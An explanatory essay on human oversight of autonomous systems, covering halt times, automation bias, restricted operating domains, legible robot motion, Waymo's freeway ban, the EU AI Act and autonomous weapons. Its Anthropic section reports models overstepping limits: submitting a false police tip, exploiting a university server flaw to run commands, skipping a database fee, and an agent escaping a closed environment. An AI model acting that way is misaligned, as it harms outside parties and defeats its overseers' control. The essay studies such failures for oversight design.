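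All four conditions are necessary, so meeting one especially well does not make up for failing another. A hospital could give its night supervisor a perfect display and a working halt button and still have poor oversight if the job is too dull for anyone to stay alert. The paper gives a similar example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, and treats the lapse as a failure of self-control because a normal person in that job could not help losing concentration. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the number of deliveries might stay alert but lack fitting intentions.

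### When a fast stop can make up for poor foresight

Overseers who cannot foresee a mistake may still prevent the harm if they can stop the system soon enough. Suppose it takes them a time *n* to notice the mistake, *d* to decide what to do and *h* to halt the system, and that the harm becomes irreversible at a time *T* after the mistake begins. Stopping the system works if

*n* + *d* + *h* < *T*

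If the supply cart takes saline to the wrong ward, *T* may be several hours, and a nurse has time to send it back. If the cart is rolling towards the stairs, *T* may be two seconds. Once an agent has sent an email, nobody can unsend it, so *T* is effectively zero and no stop is fast enough. Someone has to foresee that kind of action and forbid it, or check each email before it goes out.

AI agents can do a great deal in the time it takes to stop them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If an agent takes two actions a second, which is an assumed figure, it could take up to

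35 × 2 = 70

further actions after the decision. These might be 70 harmless searches, or they might include deleting a customer's records.

The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. Suppose that takes ten minutes. At the assumed rate of two actions per second, the agent takes 1,200 actions before the decision and up to 70 after it. Halving the halt time would prevent up to 35 actions, while halving the time before the decision would prevent 600. The whole process can take hours. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident two months earlier in which an agent reached the internet from a closed training environment. At the same assumed rate, an agent could take 18,000 actions in 2.5 hours.

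Halting a model's output also does not reverse what the model has already done, and a program that the agent started on another computer might keep running. OpenAI did reduce the need for a quick reaction by building Control Room to stop model output if the system fails and overseers can no longer use it to stop the models.

People do not need to watch a system if they can predict that it will avoid the harm in question. For example, nobody has to watch a hospital cart that follows a painted line to keep it out of an operating theatre, because the line never enters one. Reviewing a system's work afterwards can also replace watching when harm builds up slowly, as when a ward runs a little shorter of gloves each week. Neither review nor a fast stop can replace prediction when the harm would be sudden and irreversible.

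### Speed, attention and practice

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, describes several ways in which automation undermines the people who supervise it. For example, engineers often give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors in less time than a person can, but the operator then cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A programmer who supervises a coding agent has the same problem. If the agent writes 500 lines in a minute and the programmer needs an hour to read them properly, the programmer must either slow the agent down or approve code without having read it properly.

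Human overseers also have trouble staying attentive. Bainbridge cites research which found that even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare signals for more than about half an hour. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automatic system checked the engine gauges. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system switched between high and low reliability. People were much better at noticing failures when watching the gauges was their only task.

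In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts as well as novices become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not correct this. They also report that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence, affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

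A more reliable machine can do less harm even if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose a hospital's autonomous supply cart makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 deliveries and an alert supervisor catches eight of them, so two reach the wards. After an upgrade, the cart makes one mistake in 1,000 deliveries, but the supervisor has stopped paying attention and catches only one mistake in ten. On average, 0.9 mistakes per 1,000 deliveries now reach the wards. Patients are better off despite much weaker oversight, unless the remaining mistakes are much more serious than the old ones.

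Automated monitors can watch an agent in place of people, but someone then has to judge their alarms. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100,000 runs include a harmful action, and a monitor flags nine of those ten and one per cent of the harmless runs. Only nine of its roughly 1,009 alarms are real. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports similar mistakes in a related task. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which left the environments in use for longer than they should have been.

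The remaining problem is loss of practice. Operators who rarely control a plant by hand lose the skill, and Bainbridge points out that they have to take over in unusual situations, when they need more skill than normal. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and its autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft and it crashed, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the crew had no training in flying manually at high altitude. In the hospital, porters who have left restocking to the supply cart for two years may no longer know how many dressings a ward uses before a holiday, and so may not recognise a bad delivery.

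Most of this evidence comes from automatic machines. An autopilot that holds a set course and altitude has little autonomy, but pilots still stop watching it and lose practice. These problems arise because the machine is fast and usually right, and leaves people with little to do. A cautious coding agent that makes frequent mistakes might keep its supervisor more alert than a reliable lift does. Autonomy worsens these problems mainly by creating the same conditions in work that people used to do themselves, and by making it harder to say what a normal action looks like.

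A system can reduce the human attention it needs by referring only uncertain cases to a person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes a method called conformal prediction, in which a program proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one member, the program acts on it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate than people who chose freely. However, the probability holds only on average, and only while new cases resemble the ones engineers used to set up the program. If the program proposes a single wrong answer for an unfamiliar case, it acts on that answer without giving anyone a chance to correct it.

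### The paradox of autonomy and supervisability

*Human-controllable AI* holds that human control becomes more crucial as systems gain autonomy, but that direct supervision of autonomous systems is impossible because they act faster than people can react and often make decisions that people cannot understand. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points out that people often introduce an AI system because they expect it to make better decisions than human experts, and then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes.

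The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the assumption, on which the paradox seems to rest, that more automation must mean less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he replaces single scales like Sheridan and Verplank's, on which a machine can gain autonomy only if a person loses control, with two scales, one for automation and one for human control. A bicycle has little automation and leaves the rider in control. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control, because it has to inflate faster than anyone could decide. A digital camera is high on both scales. It sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can retake it.

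The camera shows that automation and control can increase together. Whether the same design would work for an autonomous agent depends on whether its user can check and discard the work as easily as a photographer can. The photographer sees the result at once, can judge it without knowing how the camera set the exposure, and loses nothing by deleting a bad picture. A user who reads and corrects an agent's draft is in a similar position, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers overnight may have signed contracts by morning that its user would have refused.

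Shneiderman's reply also concerns what people are able to control, whereas the human-factors findings concern whether they will use that ability, since a supervisor with excellent controls may not be paying attention. *Human-controllable AI* therefore proposes matching human control to risk. AI systems could make routine low-risk decisions alone and moderate-risk decisions under supervision, while people would make the final decision in high-risk work such as surgery. This would reserve human attention for the cases that most need it, but only if someone can identify those cases in advance.

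### A false tip to the police

A series of incidents at Anthropic illustrates how each step of oversight can fail. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that its Claude models took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

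In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

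An Anthropic AI model made a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder on 18 July, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and informed the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Many web pages have forms that go to real people, so someone could have foreseen that a model told to perform tasks on random pages would eventually submit one, even though nobody could have known that it would reach this particular page.

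Nobody noticed or stopped the submission at the time. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally had automated reviewers check only a sample of the records afterwards.

A person could not have intervened by stopping the model quickly, because the model needed only one action to send the tip. Only a check before submission could have prevented the tip from being sent.

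The review step eventually worked, but slowly. In August, after earlier security incidents, Anthropic had searched the records of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models for attempts to escape closed test environments. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025 and had not escaped from anything, so this search was unlikely to find the tip.

The tip did little harm because it went to spam and never reached the detectives. The police did not explain why it was sorted there, but the safeguard that worked was on the recipient's side and was not part of Anthropic's oversight.

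In the other incidents, by contrast, Claude worked around a restriction. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website, it found a script on the server that would return any file. It used the script to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in it and exploited the flaw to run commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours are forms of "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task.

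Persistence makes an autonomous system's outcomes predictable, as the route cart's detours show. An overseer might have correctly predicted that Mythos Preview would look for some way to continue its analysis without foreseeing that it would break into a server. This weakens the suggestion that overseers need to foresee only outcomes. The commands on the server are an intermediate step for the researcher who wants the analysis, but the outcome for the university. Predicting that a system will succeed is therefore enough only if people have already limited the steps it can take, or if none of those steps could harm anyone else.

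Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also built tools that blocked all the reported cases in tests. Because engineers already knew about those cases, the tests are weak evidence that the tools would block the next unexpected action.

### What Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act require

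The EU's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as programs that screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The table lists the main duties by the step of oversight they support.

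| Step | Information the provider must supply (Article 13) | What overseers must be able to do (Article 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee | The system's purpose, accuracy and limitations; foreseeable circumstances that could create risks; changes planned in advance | Understand what the system can and cannot do; decide not to use it |
| Watch | What users need to interpret the output | Detect anomalies; remain aware of automation bias |
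| Intervene | The oversight measures available | Disregard, override or reverse an output; bring the system to a halt in a safe state |
| Review | How to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant | No separate duty |

Article 14 covers much of what *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* calls epistemic access and causal power. Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does less about self-control. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine, but awareness will not be enough if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people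 to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second person may help less than lawmakers hoped, because automation bias also affects teams.

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a system has to stop. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so providers have to work out what is fast enough. A halt that takes 35 seconds might be fast enough for a program that ranks job applications but too slow for one that controls a vehicle. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* cites critics of oversight laws who want institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it. A provider could gather this evidence by secretly inserting mistakes into a trial and counting how many the overseers catch in time.

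The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, many AI agents will fall outside Articles 13 and 14, because the Act classes systems as high-risk by what people use them for rather than by how autonomous they are. A coding agent that works unsupervised on an online shop's software would usually not qualify as high-risk, while a program that ranks job applicants would, even if it had almost no autonomy.

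## Designing and limiting autonomy so that behaviour can be foreseen

Oversight is easier when people have already ruled out some of what a machine might do. A hospital, for example, can keep its operating theatres locked to an autonomous supply cart. Engineers can make a machine predictable without removing all of its autonomy. They can restrict where it works, check its actions against fixed limits, have it hand difficult cases to a person, prove that its software has certain properties, or make it signal its planned actions.

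### A restricted operating domain

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work and the authorities allow it to. For a driverless taxi, this might mean certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. Restricting the domain keeps the taxi out of situations that engineers have not tested or that it handles badly, such as fog, without changing how it chooses its actions.

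In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) explain how the car industry's safety standard ISO 21448 applies this idea. In the standard, a triggering condition is a situation that exposes a weakness in the system, such as low sun that blinds a camera. Engineers look for these conditions and then either redesign the system to cope with them or exclude them from the operating domain. They must also argue that the conditions they have not found are acceptably rare. Burton and McDermid think that some will inevitably remain in complex systems, especially ones that arise from several circumstances at once, and note that the standard gives no guidance on how many are acceptable.

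Restrictions reduce how much a vehicle can be used, and a driverless taxi kept off the road in fog earns no fares. They are also hard to enforce when they depend on circumstances rather than place. A car can use a map to find where a freeway begins, but new roadworks may not be on the map. The car then has to recognise them itself, and it may fail to do so for the same reason that it cannot drive through them safely. California has moved part of this task to officials, but only for areas they have declared closed. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require driverless cars to leave an area officials have closed during an incident and bar other driverless cars from entering it.

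### Limits checked while the system runs

Engineers can also add a simple program that checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out. If an action breaks a fixed rule, the program substitutes a safe one, such as braking. The proposed actions may come from a trained network that nobody can interpret.

Suppose the hospital requires its supply cart to be able to stop within the distance it can see. If the cart travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and slows at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of

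*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

A cart moving at 1.5 metres per second needs about 1.4 metres to stop if it has a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The checking program would limit it to 1 metre per second at a blind corner where it can see only 0.7 metres ahead. Staff still cannot predict the cart's route, but they know it will move slowly at every blind corner.

The calculation assumes that the sensors work, the floor is dry and nobody walks towards the cart. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) stress that such guarantees depend on how accurate the engineers' model is and how much the robot can observe. They propose that a robot should estimate its safety margin pessimistically. For each action, it would calculate a value that the true margin should fall below in at most, say, one per cent of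 cases. It would act only if that value was above zero, and otherwise switch to a prepared fallback. Engineers would then test the estimate, and if the true margin fell below the value in 30 of 1,000 trials, or three per cent, the estimate would be too optimistic.

A machine can keep to its limits and still be awkward to work with. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that if a planning program keeps generating unsafe movements, a checking program that acts only at the last moment may intervene abruptly or find no permitted action. They recommend making safety part of the planning from the start. Too much caution also makes a robot less useful, because one that halts or backs away whenever someone comes near cannot do tasks such as handing a person a cup.

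Rules for AI agents often list permitted or forbidden actions. Such a list can leave out an action that matters, as happened when Anthropic's model sent a form to the police.

### Handing back to a person

A machine that is unsure what to do can ask a human to decide. This makes it predictable who will decide, though not what the decision will be. Rueß (2022) observes in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that safety engineering usually relies on a human operator as the last fallback, as with aircraft autopilots.

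To hand control to a person when it is unsure, a machine has to detect its own uncertainty, and AI agents' confidence ratings are often a poor guide to it. The person also needs time. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take control. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 750 metres in that time. The car could give enough warning that its approved road is about to end, but not that a fallen ladder lies round the next bend.

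A slow machine can stop and wait for help, but its requests take up people's time. If a hospital had 20 carts that each requested help three times an hour, and each request took a porter two minutes, the carts would keep two porters fully occupied. Engineers could reduce the requests by letting the carts act on weaker evidence, but the carts would then make more mistakes.

### Machine-checked proofs

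Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input. In a machine-checked proof, each step is formal enough for a small, well-understood program to verify it.

Such proofs used to take years of expert work. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. Claude sometimes had to fix faults in the software first. Because the checking program rejects invalid steps, an unpredictable system like Claude can help make other software more predictable. Nobody needs to foresee how it will construct a proof or understand why it chose one approach over another.

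A proof guarantees only the property it states. One result from the project shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. These programs do one thing at a time and are built from a library for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with an open design. The result does not cover longer inputs or programs that do several things at once, and it does not rule out wrong answers.

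Burton and McDermid call the difference between what people intend and what they specify the *semantic gap*. Suppose engineers prove that the supply cart never exceeds 0.5 metres per second within two metres of a person its sensors have detected. The proof holds for every route the cart might take, but it does not establish that the sensors will detect a child behind a trolley, that this speed is safe for a patient on crutches, or that the saline will reach the right ward. Engineers could prove further properties, but only ones that someone has thought of and can define precisely. Making proofs easier to produce does not remove the work of identifying and defining these properties. A memory error is much easier to define than everything a driver should recognise as a closed road.

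### Predictable and legible motion

People near a machine may not know its limits or its goal, but its movement can help them work out what it is about to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. For a path *ξ* and goal *g*, predictable motion makes *P*(*ξ* | *g*) high, while legible motion makes *P*(*g* | *ξ*) high.

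The two can conflict. Suppose the supply cart crosses a lobby 10 metres long towards two doors in the far wall, one 2 metres to the left of its starting point and the other 2 metres to the right. A nurse knows that it is going to the right-hand door, but a visitor at first considers both doors equally likely. Both people expect short paths, and consider a path less likely by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra metre. The visitor judges which door the cart is going to by how far it still has to go to each. The table compares three paths, each with two straight stretches that meet halfway across the lobby.

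| Cart's position halfway across | Extra distance | How likely the nurse finds the path, compared with the direct one | Probability the visitor gives the right-hand door at halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre to the right (direct path) | None | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 metres to the right | 0.19 metres | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 3 metres to the right | 0.73 metres | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The direct path is the most predictable for the nurse but the least legible for the visitor. The visitor learns more if the cart swings out to the right, but the nurse then wonders what it is doing.

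Exaggerating a robot's path helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far the path could depart from the expected one. Exaggeration within the limit made the robot's goal clearer to novice users, but exaggeration beyond it confused them and made them less confident about the goal. The lobby calculation omits this effect because it assumes that the cart is going to one of the two doors. A visitor who saw the cart swing out 3 metres might think that it was going somewhere else or had broken down.

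In a corridor, the direct path to one end is usually both predictable and legible, but people who meet a robot there mainly need to know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide while a robot came the other way. In one condition, the robot's motion signalled which end it was heading for. In others, it moved early to one side to signal how it would pass. People changed speed less abruptly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on.

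They also preferred a robot that adapted. The two versions that chose a side in response to the person's movements scored 5.66 and 5.75 out of 9 for competence, compared with 5.05 for one whose side the researchers had fixed beforehand and 4.62 for the one that signalled its destination. Adapting made the robot harder to predict in advance, because its side depended on the person, whereas an engineer could have foreseen the fixed robot's side before anyone entered the hallway. Although people preferred the adaptive robot, it did not make their walking measurably smoother than the fixed one did.

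In a second experiment with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but they did not consistently rate the robot more highly. The participants in the first experiment came from a university and had an average age of 22, so hospital patients might respond differently.

Pagliarani and colleagues propose measuring predictability and legibility separately. They would ask people to demonstrate the movements they would choose, rather than assume that people expect short paths, and record when people step in to correct the robot. They recommend that a robot move more predictably as its uncertainty grows, with a simple and recognisable fallback. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot brings a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient, who has to be able to tell early enough where and when it will hand over the cup. They think a single unexplained lunge could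 make the robot unacceptable, even if it had handed over the cup smoothly a hundred times.

### Signals about mode and learning

Motion cannot show that a machine is learning. In 2001 Thomas Christaller and colleagues, in the German book *Robotik*, discussed what else robots should reveal. According to Gottschalk-Mazouz's summary in *Autonomie*, they proposed that robots should:

- show what they are about to do
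- be recognisable as acting autonomously, for instance by using coloured lights to indicate their operating mode
- make it clear when they are learning from use, so that users understand that they share responsibility for the result
- keep an internal log of what they learn

Gottschalk-Mazouz adds that robots should be able to say whose orders they are carrying out and why they are doing it this way, and should let a person override them.

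Staff could use a log of what the supply cart learns to see that it changed its rule for Ward 6 on Sunday and which deliveries led to the change. If a trained network drives the cart, the log might record the change only as thousands of altered numbers. Staff could still use it to restore Saturday's version, but they would lose anything useful the cart had learned since. Lights are cheaper, but they help only people who know what the colours mean, and most hospital visitors would not.

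### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relies on a restricted operating domain and has a long safety record. In September 2026 it published an analysis of its crashes over 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes its main result, that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

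An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

With a record like this, people can forecast the fleet's total number of injury crashes quite well, because rare, unpredictable crashes average out over many rides. If crashes continue at the same rate and happen independently of each other, the next 100 million miles should bring about 68 injury crashes, and very probably between 52 and 84. The chance of an injury crash on a five-mile ride would be about 3.4 in a million, but nobody could say which rides would end in one.

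Errors average out less well when many cars share a weakness. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one misreads an unusual arrangement of cones, the next may too. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

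On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV's spokesman cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones with workers and equipment (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to drive on city streets.

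The ban is consistent with the crash figures. Waymo said that the closure incident involved no collisions or injuries, so it would not have added to the count of injury crashes. A good average can also conceal poor performance in one kind of place. Suppose one per cent of the 271 million miles had been near freeway roadworks, and the injury crash rate of Waymo's cars there had matched the human average. Those miles would account for about 10 of the 185 injury crashes, and the overall reduction would still be 82 per cent, even with no reduction near roadworks.

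In May, SFist (2026) quoted a passenger whose Waymo had driven at high speed through cones in a closed section of freeway, with police behind it. Waymo paused its freeway rides, filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen such incursions, and resumed the rides later in the year. By November, the DMV could have foreseen that some cars would enter closures again if the repair was inadequate, although nobody could have predicted which car would enter which closure.

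A regulator needs the average crash rate to decide whether driverless cars should be on the roads, because it indicates how many people they will injure. To decide where they may drive, the regulator needs to know how they behave in particular kinds of situation, but it does not have to predict individual rides. Road workers behind a row of cones depend on drivers to stay out, and a low citywide crash rate does not assure them that a driverless car will. To compare driverless cars fairly with human drivers, the DMV would also need to know how often human drivers enter closures, which crash statistics do not show.

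By removing freeways from the operating domain, the DMV ensured that no driverless Waymo would enter a freeway closure in California. The restriction may also make travel less safe and less convenient. If passengers switched to cars with human drivers, and Waymo's average advantage also held on freeways, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles. The true number is probably lower, because freeways have fewer injury crashes per mile than city streets. The average also does not establish how safe Waymo's cars are on freeways.

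Potter reports that before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car's risk of entering a closure it meets is below one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 successes in a row. A car with a risk of exactly one in 1,000 would still have about a five per cent chance of passing 3,000 closures without a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect some of this evidence without passengers. The test closures would have to vary as much as real ones do, because 3,000 trips past the same cones would provide little evidence of how the cars handle a different layout.

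## Autonomous weapons: the dispute over predictability in practice

The laws of war require military commanders to judge the effects of each attack before they launch it, so commanders cannot rely on averages in the way a regulator of self-driving cars can. California, for example, could take Waymo's cars off its freeways without predicting what would happen on any single ride. At UN talks in Geneva, governments have debated for more than a decade whether commanders can still judge an attack's effects when a weapon picks its own targets.

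### What a commander has to foresee

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The article also prohibits an attack if the civilian harm that "may be expected" would be excessive compared with the military advantage "anticipated". Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify their targets.

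The words "expected" and "anticipated" in the proportionality rule refer to a forecast made before the attack. A commander who had good reason to expect no civilian deaths may therefore have acted lawfully even if a freak accident killed someone. But without a basis for an estimate, a commander cannot compare the expected civilian harm with the anticipated military advantage.

This forecast covers effects, not every step that leads to them. An artillery officer doesn't know where each fragment of a shell will land, but does know roughly how far fragments fly. Similarly, the path an autonomous weapon takes to its target may not matter, but its choice of target does, because that choice is an action of the weapon that also determines who gets hurt.

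In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, Pakistan's delegate says that people need more than predictability. Commanders can judge a weapon's effects beforehand only if they can anticipate its behaviour, and they can rely on that judgment only if the weapon consistently behaves as anticipated. After an attack, investigators need to trace and explain what the weapon did before they can hold anyone accountable.

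### UNIDIR's study of predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examines the predictability and understandability of AI systems. It starts from the view that a system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand.

"Predictability" can mean that a system performs as consistently as it did in tests, that people can anticipate its individual actions, or that they can anticipate the effects of using it. A system can be predictable in one sense but not in another. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. Its users may rightly expect a good map, but they cannot know which turns the drone will take because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Any autonomous system is somewhat unpredictable in this way, even if it never malfunctions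 and contains no AI.

Understandability, like transparency, depends on the observer. Understanding a weapon can partly make up for gaps in testing. Someone who knows that a weapon finds tanks by their heat can foresee that it might mistake a burning lorry for one, even if nobody tested it on burning lorries. Users can also predict the behaviour of a weapon they don't understand well if it has a long test record and they use it in conditions similar to those of the tests.

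Other writers treat predictability as part of transparency. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists it as one dimension, along with reliability. A government that used the word this broadly could call a weapon transparent because it had performed well in trials, even if nobody knew how it recognised its targets.

### The Red Cross, American and British positions

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and limit the targets, location and duration of use of all other autonomous weapons.

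The ICRC has kept to the main points of this position. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a draft UN rule against using lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also proposes restricting these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but they may get off before an autonomous weapon strikes it. This restriction would make a weapon's effects easier to foresee without simplifying its program.

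The US Defense Department issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive doesn't prohibit any category of weapon for being unpredictable. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't have to mean approving every shot. It also requires realistic tests of whether a weapon works as anticipated against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or stop or get further instructions.

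Both the ICRC and the US government therefore require foresight, but the ICRC wants a treaty prohibiting weapons whose effects cannot be foreseen, while the US government prefers to rely on existing law and its own testing. In September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate accepted the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects but opposed a new prohibition, arguing that existing prohibitions already cover the matter. An army that tests its weapons thoroughly might satisfy both positions. The ICRC's approach offers more protection against an army that tests them badly, provided the army's government joins and obeys the treaty.

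The British armed forces' doctrine on unmanned aircraft stated that an autonomous aircraft's overall activity would be predictable, though its individual actions might not be. That statement is a poor guide to current policy. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee found that the government had no operational definition of autonomous weapons and urged it to adopt one.

The doctrine's distinction between overall activity and individual actions suits a surveillance flight better than an attack, in which a single unpredicted action can harm civilians. If an autonomous aircraft searches a valley for tanks, destroys nine and also hits a school bus, its overall activity may have been just what its commander predicted, even though the strike on the bus was not.

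### A mine, a missile-defence gun and a drone that learns

Comparing three weapons helps to separate the effects of autonomy from those of time, area and learning. The first is a pressure mine. The second is a gun such as the Phalanx, which protects a ship by tracking and shooting at incoming missiles once the crew has switched it to automatic. The third is a hypothetical drone that searches for military trucks with a trained neural network and keeps learning from what it sees.

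| | Pressure mine | Missile-defence gun | Learning drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an attack | Enough weight | A radar track with a threatening speed and course | Anything its network classifies as a military truck |
| Does that rule change in use? | No | No | Yes |
| How long it can attack | Possibly decades | While the crew leaves it on automatic | Hours on each flight |
| What is hardest to foresee | Who will step on it | Harmless objects that look like missiles | What it will classify as a target next month |

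A landmine is a very simple automatic device that predictably explodes under enough weight, but nobody can predict whether a soldier or a farmer will step on it. The risk to civilians also grows the longer the mine stays in place, even though its mechanism doesn't change. Suppose the chance that a civilian steps on it is one in 1,000 each day. If it stays active and nobody clears it, the chance that it harms a civilian is about 3 per cent over 30 days and 97 per cent over ten years.

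Lawmakers have already dealt with this problem by limiting how long weapons stay active. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the UN talks take place, covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least nine in ten must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

More autonomy could make a mine's victims easier to foresee. A mine that could distinguish a tank from a tractor, and controlled when it exploded, would have more autonomy than one that reacts to weight. If it recognised vehicles accurately, a commander could be much surer that it would not kill a farmer.

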